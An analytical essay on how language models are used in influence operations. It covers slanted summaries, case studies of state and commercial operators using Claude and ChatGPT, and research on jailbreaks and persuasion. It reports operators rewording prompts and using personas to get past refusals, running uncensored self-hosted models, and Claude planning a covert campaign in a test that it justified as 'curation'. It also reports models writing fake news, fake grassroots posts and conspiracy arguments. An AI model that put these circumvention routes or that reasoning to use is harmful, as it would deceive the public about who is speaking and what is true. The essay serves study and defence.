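The bus item would mislead even without the false byline. The Danish article reports three favourable and three unfavourable results, and the short version has room for only three of them. There are 20 ways to choose those three, including one that gives only the good news and one that gives only the bad. A fact-checker who tested each sentence separately would approve all 20 versions, even the two one-sided ones.

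The bad-news version misleads because readers assume that a news writer has picked the facts that matter most and would have mentioned any large rise in passengers. The consultant can rely on that assumption instead of stating the false conclusion that public ownership made the buses worse.

Shortening an article means choosing what to keep, so a model can't avoid the problem by refusing to choose. It could choose more fairly, for example by keeping one good result in the 120 words unless the user says otherwise. That would help an editor who didn't want to mislead readers, but the consultant could delete the sentence containing that result.

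Genuine news reports mislead in this way too. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024) quotes the researcher Jennifer Allen on the most popular Facebook story before the 2020 US election. The story reported that military ballots had been found in the trash, most of them votes for Donald Trump. This was true, but the headline left out that there were only nine ballots, seven of them for Trump.

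Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated how much influence such content can have, in a study of COVID-19 vaccines that they published in *Science* in 2024. They reasoned that a story affects the public only if people see it and it changes their minds:

impact = effect on each viewer × number of views

MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes how researchers measured both the effect of vaccine headlines and how many people saw them. In randomised experiments, they showed thousands of people headlines from 130 stories about the vaccine and asked whether they intended to get vaccinated. A separate group rated the headlines for qualities such as plausibility and political leaning. The quality that reliably predicted a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was bad for people's health. The researchers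 then used ratings and language software to predict the effect of all 13,206 vaccine links widely viewed on Facebook in the first three months of 2021, and combined each prediction with Facebook's record of how many users had seen the link.

CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*, a news report from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, describes a study that compared links Facebook's fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation with unflagged links that cast doubt on the vaccine. The unflagged links lowered the intention to get vaccinated by an estimated 2.28 percentage points per Facebook user, about 46 times the 0.05-point reduction from the flagged links.

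Exposure accounts for almost the whole difference. Flagged links received 8.7 million views, or 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine links. One *Chicago Tribune* story, about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a COVID vaccine, received 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links. The article said the cause of death was not yet known, but the headline implied that the vaccine was to blame. Most people on social media probably never open the article.

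The flagged falsehoods were more persuasive to the people who saw them. So if impact grows in proportion to views, the unflagged links must have had more than 46 times as many views as the flagged ones, or more than 400 million. This fits CIDRAP's statement that people viewed the unflagged links hundreds of millions of times.

The estimates have several weak points. The researchers measured vaccination intentions rather than vaccinations, and they predicted the effect of most links without testing them. Their figure of three million Americans who might otherwise have had the vaccine is a rough extrapolation. Some unflagged links may also be false, since fact-checkers can't read everything. And if Facebook showed flagged stories to fewer people, that could explain some of the gap. Still, the difference is 46-fold, so even fairly serious errors would not reverse it.

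Narayanan and Kapoor cite a fiftyfold difference, evidently from an earlier version of the same research, as evidence that a model that never wrote falsehoods could still serve disinformation. The research partly supports them, because it shows that true stories can mislead a great many people. But the unflagged stories were influential because well-known newspapers published them, and a model can't give the consultant the *Tribune*'s readers. An operator who switched from false stories to slanted true ones on the same obscure website would probably persuade each reader a little less, but fact-checkers would have nothing to flag.

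Selection of this kind was central to the covert election campaign that Claude planned in *Transformer*'s test. Stokel-Walker reports that Claude told the organisers to make sure "the right true things reach the right angry people", and added, "That's not disinformation. It's curation." Claude was correct if disinformation means only false content. But the plan also called for 135 invented TikTok users to spread the true content, so people who saw the posts would have been wrong about who was speaking to them and why. That makes the campaign disinformation in the wider sense.

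### The cost of refusing ordinary work

A developer could make models more reluctant to translate, shorten or slant the news, but this could block far more honest requests than deceptive ones. Suppose that a model receives a million requests to translate news articles, and that 100 of them come from people who mean to deceive. If the requests look alike, a filter that refuses 1% of them will block, on average, one deceptive request and 9,999 honest ones. Anyone refused can use another model or an ordinary translation program, so the filter inconveniences honest users without necessarily preventing the deception.

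Journalists would be the first to notice if a model always balanced unflattering facts with flattering ones. Cutting an agency report to fit the page and choosing what goes at the top are a large part of an editor's job, and the most newsworthy fact is often unflattering. A model that always balanced a budget overrun with a rise in passengers would improve some articles but obscure the news in others. It would also be a nuisance to a reporter investigating a council that really had wasted public money.

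A translator has to be faithful to a text even when it is false. A court needs to know what a defendant wrote, and fact-checkers who monitor foreign propaganda need it in their own language with the lies intact. OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave make some allowance for such work. According to thezvi's summary in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the models may transform certain restricted material, such as hazardous information, but never sexual content involving minors. The reason is presumably that somebody who supplies a dangerous text already has it, so translating it adds little danger. This reasoning is weaker for false news, because a translated lie can reach people who couldn't have read the original.

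Campaigners argue one side by profession, and a leaflet that gives only the arguments against public buses is not dishonest as long as it names the bus company that paid for it. If models refused to write one-sided text, they would hinder these campaigners as well as those who hide their sponsors. If they refused only the causes they classed as harmful, the developer would be taking sides in disputes it should not decide, such as a local argument about buses. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI writes that training models to choose which instructions to obey by the company's own view of what is good for society would put it "in the position of adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

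The public has no settled view of where to draw the line. Xu and colleagues asked 95 people about seven requests that could serve good or bad purposes. Of these people, 54% were inclined to answer a request about common scam techniques and 14% to refuse it, while 66% would have refused a request about a bomb made in a school laboratory.

A satirist who wants to mock Brackwater's council might ask for a serious-sounding news story saying that the council has bought a submarine to replace the number 12 bus, with a quotation from the harbourmaster. The story could be a joke or a hoax, depending on where it appears and whether readers can tell it is satire. Labelling it as satire would spoil the joke for honest readers, and a hoaxer would remove the label.

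## What influence operators have asked models to do

The bus company's consultant in Brackwater is invented, but real influence operators give language models much the same work. In September 2026 Anthropic described nine operations that had used Claude. Governments and state media ran some of them, and marketing firms or supporters of a political party ran others. OpenAI has published similar cases since early 2024. Many of the operators wanted translation, editing or office paperwork. Some asked openly for fake news or fake public opinion, and a few reworded their requests after being refused. Anthropic and OpenAI seldom publish the prompts, so readers often can't tell whether an operator used a jailbreak.

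### Editing and translation

Four people used Claude to write and edit material for Russian state media. One of them, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, had Claude turn Romanian and Moldovan news, opinion polls and opposition social media posts into Russian-language articles. These ran on Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and on the state news agency RIA Novosti. A contractor had Claude turn Telegram posts into articles in Latin American Spanish for Sputnik's Spanish service and for a Telegram channel that posed as independent. An employee of a state-owned outlet gave Claude newswire reports and statements from the Defence Ministry and the foreign intelligence service, and asked for captions, headlines and voiceover scripts for live television.

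On their face, these tasks were permitted. Much of the deception came later, when a chain of outlets repeated the same story so that it seemed independently confirmed. But one operator plainly asked for misleading content. When Claude marked some claims as unverified, the operator told it to drop the caveats and present everything as confirmed. Anthropic doesn't report whether Claude complied.

The people behind "Stop News", a Russian operation that OpenAI exposed in 2024 and found again in 2025, asked ChatGPT to do a series of small jobs. They pasted in a long Russian text and had ChatGPT turn it into a short video script, translate the script into French, and write hashtags and a description to help people find the video. In the most elaborate cases, they cut the Russian script into two-sentence pieces and had ChatGPT write a prompt for each, apparently to give to another company's video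 generator. An AI-generated newsreader presented some of the results on YouTube and TikTok, praising Russia's role in Africa and criticising France's.

One of the captions had a grammatical mistake, "ces" for "ses", that wasn't in ChatGPT's translation. OpenAI concluded that somebody had transcribed the caption from the soundtrack and that nobody with good French had checked it. The operation used the model mostly as a cheap translator, and it translated better than anybody on the staff.

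Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The agency asked Claude for original articles and for new versions of real journalists' work, slanted to suit each audience. Sometimes it asked for the same story rewritten to support opposite political sides. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, under the names of reporters who didn't exist. Every prompt specified the format, exact length and number of links, so that software could publish the result automatically.

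Anthropic mentions no refusals in this case. It describes the output as "fabricated news stories" in one place and as rewritten real articles in another, so it is unclear how many stories were false and how many were only slanted. It would be odd for a real newspaper to request opposite versions of the same story, but a request for either version alone looks ordinary.

Operators also ask models for opinions that many people sincerely hold. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of accounts that probably belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese company working for provincial governments. Posing as Americans, the team posted short comments and comic strips, made with ChatGPT, about data centres pushing up household electricity bills. The team drew on a real regional newspaper's reporting and linked to real news stories.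 The clearest falsehood was the posters' claim to be American. OpenAI has an interest in this debate because it depends on data centres, but it accepts that the operators were exploiting concerns Americans already had.

This pattern is older than language models. Russian troll farms were offices where workers ran fake American accounts. Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations for OpenAI, has pointed out that these workers mostly didn't post false claims and were more likely to give an opinion about a candidate.

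### Pitches, promotion and paperwork

Sometimes operators use the model only to help place, promote or report on the main text, not to write it. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, covers an Iranian operation that the company calls "Bogus Bylines". According to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), the operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to improve their long articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and to prepare pitches to editors. Freelance writers ask for this kind of help every day. About a dozen publications ran or reprinted nearly 100 of the articles.

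OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a think tank invented by a Russian operation. The institute claimed to be based in Israel and published a "sovereignty index" that was favorable to Russia. The operators had ChatGPT write social media posts promoting the institute and told it to hide any linguistic clue that they were Russian. ChatGPT didn't write the institute's articles, so an investigator looking only for its text would have found the posts but missed the articles. OpenAI checked 36 of the articles and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some of it attributed to the wrong people. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, the institute also listed at least three of the Council's current and former experts as affiliates, none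 of whom had heard of it.

The other operation in OpenAI's October report, a Russian one called "Dark Clark", used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) adds that in most cases OpenAI did not see the operators use its models for campaign material. When the operators did use them for this, they asked for fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. OpenAI's policy forbids such forgeries, but Antoniuk doesn't mention whether the operators needed a jailbreak.

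In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to help manage the staff of Radio Lengo Songo. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote job descriptions, a dismissal procedure, and employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. The operator then scored employees' articles and asked Claude whom to keep or fire. Apart from the loyalty clause, much of this would be routine in any company.

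### Open requests for fake news and fake opinion

One person in the Gaibandha district of Bangladesh made requests that were probably much like the plain ones in JailNewsBench. The operator used a program named "fake_news_3.py" to ask Claude for batches of 15 headlines, three detailed false stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. The stories supported the Awami League, which lost power in 2024, and accused its opponents of being foreign agents. The operator meant the stories for video livestreams aimed at rural supporters with limited literacy, and wanted them written simply "so even village people understand".

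Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 false stories and 1,500 image prompts, or at least 100 batches. The operator rotated through 29 accounts to avoid detection and usage limits, so each account produced three or four batches on average.

Anthropic's description of the case mentions neither a jailbreak nor a refusal. Most likely the program made a plain request and Claude carried it out, but the prompt isn't public. If it contained a jailbreak, the program would have sent it with every batch. The prompt also may not have contained the words "fake news", which appear in the program's name and in the operator's internal messages. A program's name reaches the model only if someone includes it in the prompt. If the prompt didn't contain those words, the JailNewsBench results suggest that Claude was much less likely to refuse.

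In Kenya, an operator asked Claude for batches of exactly 50 tweets and told it to make them look like spontaneous comments from the public. Many of the tweets praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and others claimed that the opposition coalition was breaking up. The operator supplied the topics, talking points and hashtags, and used the same template to advertise retail brands. The request openly asked for a false impression of who was praising the minister, though some of the praise may have been deserved. Claude Opus 5 declined a similar request in Anthropic's testing because the tweets could be used for astroturfing. Anthropic doesn't name the model that the Kenyan operator used, so we can't tell whether a newer one would have refused.

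Three Iranian accounts belonged to people working within or for state propaganda bodies. They had Claude write campaign plans and manuals, and posts that seemed to come from foreign writers or ordinary citizens. In one campaign they attributed false claims to the American research institutes CSIS, Brookings and RAND. They used foreign phone numbers and software that hid their location, but repeatedly told Claude where they were and whom they worked for.

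Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that a model can't stop misuse because it lacks the context doesn't fit these conversations well. The Iranian operators supplied the context themselves, and Anthropic still reports no refusals. Such conversations contained enough information to suggest misuse, so better safety training might have helped.

### Refusals and second attempts

The clearest account of someone getting past a refusal involves Malaysia. BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, used Claude to build an election platform with about 1,000 fake X accounts, a fake news site called *Malaysia Pulse*, and dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil society groups. The company sold access to the platform as a service.

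This one case seems to include all three routes. For *Malaysia Pulse*, the operator had Claude rewrite real Malaysian news reports several times, then published the rewrites under invented names. The site also ran Russian and Chinese state media articles with the source removed. Some requests were more open, such as one for a million artificial views for the prime minister's account. Claude refused, or partly refused, at several points. It identified one dossier as material for political defamation and objected to language that plainly suggested a psychological operation. According to Anthropic, the operator then "negotiated sanitized wording" and kept building towards the same capability.

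The rewording counts as a jailbreak, even if the operator only replaced an alarming phrase with a bland one. Anthropic hasn't published the new wording or Claude's replies, so it's unclear whether Claude gave the operator everything it had first refused or only a milder version.

Similarly, when Claude pointed out to the operator in the Central African Republic that the scores for employees' articles gave weight to politics, the operator relabelled that part in neutral terms and kept it. The operator also wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator switched to a story with anonymous sources. Anthropic doesn't say whether the new story still named anyone.

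Some operators respond to a refusal by doing the work elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, soon to become Japan's prime minister. The plan had six parts, including negative comments from fake accounts, complaints to politicians from people posing as foreign residents, and accusations of far-right sympathies. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month the same user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign. The campaign had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help and followed five of the six parts.

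The request to polish the report appeared to be a permitted task. The refusal had delayed the campaign by two weeks at most. OpenAI found posts that matched the plan but saw no sign that its models had written them. Its account gives no indication that the user tried a jailbreak. The user had other tools and hundreds of colleagues, and may not have thought a jailbreak was worth the trouble.

Refusals could also be inconsistent within a single company's service. The Chinese team that wrote about data centres also asked ChatGPT for comments insulting Li Ying, a dissident known online as "Teacher Li". OpenAI reports that its models refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on him. But a second group of Chinese accounts in the same report, which OpenAI calls "Tech and Tariffs", obtained antisemitic comments and comments harassing dissidents. The second group may have used a jailbreak,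 worded its requests more mildly or been lucky, but the report doesn't show which.

In two of Anthropic's cases, which are the hardest to classify, operators gave Claude a character to play. A network linked to an exiled Iranian opposition movement, the People's Mojahedin, had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and told it that it was now that person. Claude then held live political conversations with the activist's contacts, who apparently didn't know they were talking to a machine. In the other case, an operator working for officials of the United Arab Emirates gave Claude a persona called "Deadshot", whose mission was to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood. A standing file repeated that mission across hundreds of sessions.

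In the first case the operators wanted the impersonation itself, and in the second the file may only have saved the operator from explaining the job each time, although both look like role-play jailbreaks. Anthropic doesn't report whether Claude would have refused the same requests without the characters.

### Operators who run their own models

An operator can avoid both refusals and the developer's scrutiny by running an altered open-weight model on a private server. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), a report by the security company Recorded Future, concludes that the Russian network CopyCop very probably does this. The network set up more than 300 websites between January and September 2025, most of which posed as news outlets. Recorded Future attributes the sites to John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, with support from Russian military intelligence.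 The US Treasury and the *Washington Post* had already reported that the same agency paid for Dougan's servers.

Some of the evidence comes from Dougan himself. At a public discussion in Moscow in January 2025, he complained that Western models were biased against Russia and mentioned an "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama. In an interview on French television, he showed a program that called a tool for running models locally. A server linked to him had a login page for different software, which people use to chat with models they host themselves. Some CopyCop articles also contained messages from the model to its user that nobody had deleted, one of which gave January 2023 as the model's knowledge cutoff.

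Recorded Future suggests two candidates, both Llama models with eight billion parameters, largely because they are the most popular versions without safeguards. But it refers to Llama 3 in some places and Llama 3.1 in others, and models often give the wrong cutoff date for themselves. The evidence of self-hosting is therefore much stronger than the evidence for either model.

Removing a model's refusals, for example by suppressing the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found, can make the model worse at following instructions. CopyCop's operators wanted articles in a fixed format that software could publish, but they sometimes got a request for clarification instead, and the software published that. LKM asked Claude for the same kind of output, and Anthropic doesn't mention this problem, but Anthropic could see what LKM was doing and closed the account.

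Avoiding refusals may not have been CopyCop's main reason for running models on a private server. Even with its safety training intact, the small Llama 3 model in JailNewsBench carried out most plain requests. Dougan publicly complained about the models' political outlook and had asked the Russian news agency TASS for articles to train them on. A private server allows that training and keeps foreign companies from seeing the prompts.

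The Chinese user who asked about Takaichi described something similar. The status reports mention teams in one province experimenting with the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 on their own machines, although OpenAI could not confirm this. Other Chinese operators kept using ChatGPT, even to criticise American technology policy. OpenAI says it doesn't know why. They may have preferred its English, or they may not have been given another model.

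### How far the texts travelled

Both companies rate operations on the Breakout Scale, a six-step scale from the Brookings Institution, an American research institute. It measures how far an operation has spread beyond its own accounts. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* explains Categories 1, 2 and 6. In Category 1, the material stays within a single community or platform. In Category 2, it reaches several communities on one platform, or one community on several platforms. In Category 3, it reaches several communities on several platforms. In Category 4, mainstream media have picked it up, and in Category 5, prominent people have. In Category 6, it has led to a change of policy or some other concrete action, such as violence.

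The companies assigned the categories below. The routes are a judgement based on their descriptions.

| Operation | Route, as far as known | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Kenyan tweets | Plain requests | 1 |
| "Tech and Tariffs" | Unclear | 1 |
| "Stop News" | Permitted tasks | 2 (at first 3) |
| LKM's news sites | Mostly permitted tasks | 2 |
| Malaysian election platform | All three | 2 |
| Impersonation of an Iranian activist | Unclear | 2 |
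| Bangladeshi fake news | Apparently plain requests | 3 |
| Iranian propaganda bodies | Plain requests | 3 |
| "Deadshot" | Unclear | 3 |
| International Burke Institute | Mostly permitted tasks | Low 3 |
| "Fish Food" | Unclear | High 3 |
| Radio Lengo Songo | Plain requests, some reworded | 4 |
| "Trolling Stone" | Mostly permitted tasks | Low 4 |
| "No Bell" | Mostly permitted tasks | Low 4 |
| "Dark Clark" | Mostly permitted tasks | 5 |

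Anthropic did not rate the four Russian state media accounts. The outputs it could trace ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to text that aired on television. OpenAI did not rate the campaign against Takaichi, which did very badly. None of the campaign's YouTube videos that OpenAI found had more than four views. According to the same user's reports, one unit made over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (0.3%) received more than 300 shares or comments.

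The operations that reached furthest mostly did so through established outlets. Radio Lengo Songo broadcast its material daily on FM. In "Trolling Stone", the operators used ChatGPT to translate articles about Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged cult leader under arrest in Argentina, and regional Argentinian news sites seem to have published some of them. In "No Bell", African news sites ran commentaries by "Dr Manuel Godsin", supposedly a Norwegian-trained academic. OpenAI found 53 articles under that name and no credible evidence that the author exists. "Trolling Stone" and "No Bell" had little success on social media.

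"Fish Food", which supplied comments to a pro-Russian network called Rybar, used one prompt to generate seven tweets, and six accounts each posted one. The most viewed tweet had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers. The least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. The tweets weren't identical, so the wording may have made some difference, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 2,600 to one.

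"Dark Clark" has the highest rating, and Bot Mutiny reports that it is the first Category 5 operation that OpenAI has disrupted. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes how the operation reached that rating. The operators claimed to have impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported on one of the events, and a Polish outlet then wrote about it. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban for Bandera's supporters.

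OpenAI learned of this from a report that the operators had written with ChatGPT for their superiors. The rating therefore applies to a hoax that began with a fake email address, and doesn't show that ChatGPT's text reached the European Parliament. OpenAI found that the operators took credit in other reports for events they hadn't caused, so they may also have overstated their role in this one.

Ratings can also change or differ between companies. OpenAI first put "Stop News" in Category 3 because British websites appeared to have agreed to carry its articles. Researchers later showed that the operators had probably exploited technical flaws to add the articles without permission, and OpenAI lowered the rating to 2. By August 2025 the operation's main X account had 172 followers. Its YouTube channel had about 255,000 views across 50 videos, but OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had shared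 the videos further.

Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category 3 because matching videos appeared on several channels and platforms, though it said it found no evidence of a wider audience. OpenAI put "Nine—emdash Line", a Chinese operation that posted on several platforms and got most of its replies from its own accounts, in Category 2. Based on the published descriptions, the two operations could easily have received the same rating.

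No operation in Categories 4 and 5 is known to have needed a jailbreak to spread. The Malaysian platform, the clearest case of rewording prompts after refusals, reached only Category 2. Fifteen operations are far too few for a reliable comparison, but access to a newspaper or radio station seems to have mattered more than how the operator obtained the text.

### What the companies can't see

The published cases don't reveal how common each route is. A company finds some of the operations that use its models and publishes some of those:

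published cases = operations that used the model × share detected × share published

If Anthropic detects half of all operations and publishes half of those it detects, its nine cases imply 36 operations. If it detects 2% and still publishes half, they imply 900. Nobody outside the company knows either share, and the company can't know what share it detects. Its own systems don't catch everything first, because two of the nine investigations began with outside tips. One tip came from a project that tracks the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, and the other came from OpenAI.

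Some operators are much easier to catch than others. The Iranians named their employers, and the Bangladeshi operator sent requests in a fixed pattern. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the Russians behind "Dark Clark" were trying to save themselves work with AI, and that this helped get them caught. The published cases probably undercount permitted tasks, which leave less evidence. They could also undercount successful jailbreaks, if the disguise that gets past the model also gets past the company's filters.

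None of the first five operations that OpenAI reported, in 2024, scored above Category 2, as Dark Reading noted at the time. Ratings have since risen. This may be because OpenAI now has more cases to choose from, and companies have good reasons to publish the more striking ones, which are more useful as warnings and attract more attention. Alternatively, operators may have become more skilful, or OpenAI may have become better at tracing their work.

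Each company also can no longer track an operator who moves to a rival's model or a private server, unless matching posts turn up on social media. OpenAI learned that the campaign against Takaichi had gone ahead when the user its model had refused came back two weeks later to have a report polished.

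## How persuasive the text is, and whether a jailbreak weakens it

A jailbreak that gets past a refusal may still produce a poor article, because it can distract the model or alter the task. In the one large test on news articles, though, fake news from jailbreaks and fake news from plain requests differed little in how convincing they were. If jailbreaks had made the text much less convincing, plain requests would be more dangerous even on models where they work less often. How far a false text changes opinion seems to depend much more on how people come across it than on whether a jailbreak was used.

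### The jailbreak tax

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured how much worse a model's answers become after a jailbreak. This is hard to measure with harmful requests because only an expert can judge whether instructions for a bomb would work, and the tester needs a version of the model without safeguards for comparison.

Nikolić and colleagues therefore used questions with known answers, mainly school mathematics and multiple-choice biology, and made models treat them as forbidden. They instructed or trained several Llama models to refuse the whole subject. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded maths problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking, and the model's existing safety training made it refuse 92.8% of them. Because the odd wording alone might have confused the model, they also wrote a version about unicorns and magic potions, and kept only the problems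 it could solve in that form.

The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's normal accuracy that disappears:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) ÷ normal accuracy

The accuracy after the jailbreak covers only questions that the model answered, so refusals don't raise the tax. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of the school mathematics problems. With one jailbreak, in which another model keeps rewriting the prompt until Llama answers, it got only about 8% of its answers right, a tax of about 91%.

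Other jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy. One of them, which fills the prompt with example dialogues where the assistant answers forbidden questions, left Llama's accuracy nearly intact. So the model had kept its abilities through the safety training, and the loss came from particular jailbreaks. How much a method reduced accuracy had no clear relation to how often it succeeded. Accuracy didn't fall less in larger models or more on harder problems. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, two methods got an answer more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

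The jailbreak tax may not apply to prose, because a false news story can still mislead readers despite the kind of mistake that would make a calculation wrong. In one of the drug-trafficking problems, a jailbroken model explained its working in detail but misapplied some pay rises and answered 7 kilograms instead of 20. If the resident of Brackwater wants a report that the council has sold the library for £3 million and the model writes £2 million, the report will mislead the neighbours just as badly.

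Some faults would still matter, such as a change of subject or a story that contradicts itself. Nikolić and colleagues also mention an earlier test, AgentHarm, in which jailbroken models lost little ability on harmful multi-step tasks, though the test used only one jailbreak. None of this work measured how well a jailbroken model writes news.

### Harmfulness scores in JailNewsBench

JailNewsBench comes closer, because its judging models also scored the articles on the eight scales of harmfulness. These are the averages, out of 4, for each kind of request:

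| Model | Plain request | Labelled request | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Claude 4 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-70B | 2.4 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek-8B | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Llama3-70B | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Llama3-8B | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Kaneko and colleagues cite the work on the jailbreak tax and conclude that lower quality is "an inherent property" of getting past refusals. Their results support this only if the comparison is with labelled requests. Jailbreak scores were then lower for seven models and equal for two. Compared with plain requests, they were lower for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-8B, equal for Claude 4 and higher for the other six. The average over all nine models is 2.5 for both plain requests and jailbreaks. (In their text, Kaneko and colleagues write that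 harmfulness rises from labelled to plain to jailbreak requests, which reverses the order they were evidently trying to describe.)

Even GPT-5's drop from 2.9 to 2.6 may not be a loss of quality, because the scores cover only requests that the model answered. Out of every 100 requests, GPT-5 wrote about 51 articles without a jailbreak and 75 with one. If the jailbreak left the original 51 unchanged, with an average of 2.9, the 24 extra articles would need to average about 2.0 to bring the overall score down to 2.6. In that case, the jailbreak would have added weaker articles without making any of the original ones worse. It could also have hidden a real loss, if the extra articles scored higher because they were on more harmful subjects that the model had been refusing. The averages don't show which of these happened.

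Labelled requests have the same problem to a greater degree, since GPT-5 answered only about a tenth of them. But their high scores may have a simpler explanation. These requests mention fake news, which makes it clear that the user wants something invented, so a model that answers is probably less likely to ignore the instruction and rewrite the true article. JailNewsBench counts such a rewrite as an answer, but the rewrite scores low on two of the eight scales, which measure how far the article contradicts its source and how fully it follows the malicious instruction.

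Harmfulness is also different from persuasiveness. An article gets more marks if it sounds opinionated and conspiratorial, and fewer if it sounds neutral, although a neutral tone may be what convinces a sceptical reader. Two other scales depend largely on the subject, so a false report about Brackwater's library would lose marks for being local, however many neighbours believed it. The judging models' rankings agreed moderately well with those of native speakers (a correlation of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the speakers were ranking harm too, not persuasiveness.

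Kaneko and colleagues did find one modest cost of jailbreaks. The judging models flagged 4.4% of GPT-5's outputs as ungrammatical or meaningless after plain requests and 8.1% after jailbreaks. The figure rose for all nine models, most of all for the two Llama models. If we put the share of well-formed outputs into the formula for the jailbreak tax, GPT-5's tax is

(95.6 − 91.9) ÷ 95.6 ≈ 4%

and the highest, for Llama3-8B, is about 7%. The real cost may be lower still. Refusals are usually well written, and plain requests produce more of them, which makes the outputs look more fluent as a group.

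The details of a plain request seem to matter more than adding a jailbreak. When Kaneko and colleagues gave GPT-5 a news passage and asked for "a piece of misinformation" based on it, the articles scored about 1.8, which was 0.8 below the jailbroken ones. The plain requests in the main test specified what the story should imply and often told the model to shock readers, and the resulting articles scored 2.9. The difference between the scores for these two kinds of plain request is more than three times the difference between the main test's plain score and the jailbreak score.

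### Models that argue for conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a chatbot instructed to argue either for or against the theory, and rated their belief again. Fact-checking software classified 91% of the theories as false.

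These are the results for chatbots with instructions to argue for the theory:

| Model | Tried to argue for the theory | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 97% | 26.5% | +13.6 |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 22.8% | +11.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 85.2% | 5.9% | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
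| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

None of these conditions used a disguised prompt to jailbreak the model. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that had lost its safeguards through further training. The researchers expected the ordinary GPT-4o to resist, but it argued for the theories just as readily. Its effect was slightly smaller, but the difference could easily be due to chance. A jailbreak would therefore have made almost no difference.

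The last four models also had their normal safeguards, and the instructions explicitly allowed them to invent evidence. Three of them complied nearly every time. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory instead, and participants came to believe it less. Getting GPT-5.2 to promote a conspiracy theory would probably have required a jailbreak, but Costello and colleagues did not test whether one would work or how persuasive the result would be.

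The participants didn't know about the instructions, so they were in the same position as the neighbours in Brackwater who put honest questions to Ask the Council.

Arguments against the theories worked about as well on average as arguments for them. GPT-4o without safeguards lowered belief by 12.1 points when instructed to. Belief moved by at least 40 points in the intended direction for 16% of people who heard the case against a theory, compared with 7% of those who heard the case in favour. But participants rated the chatbot that promoted the theory as more informative and more collaborative. One likely reason is that they had picked theories they half believed, so this chatbot was agreeing with them.

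Telling the model to use only accurate arguments cut the effect of promoting a theory by about two-thirds and hardly affected arguments against it. In some conversations the model began setting out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points. In the rest, it argued for the theory as instructed and kept 64% of the ordinary model's effect, largely by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, as the resident of Brackwater did with the four true notes. Even without the instruction, most of GPT-4o's claims were true. In the most accurate quarter of the ordinary model's conversations, belief still rose by 11.5 points, almost as much as in its average conversation.

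Corrections worked very well. After the first experiment, another chatbot told the participants that the model had misled them and rebutted each false claim. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the experiment. In the second experiment, one person's belief that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99, then fell to 10 after the correction.

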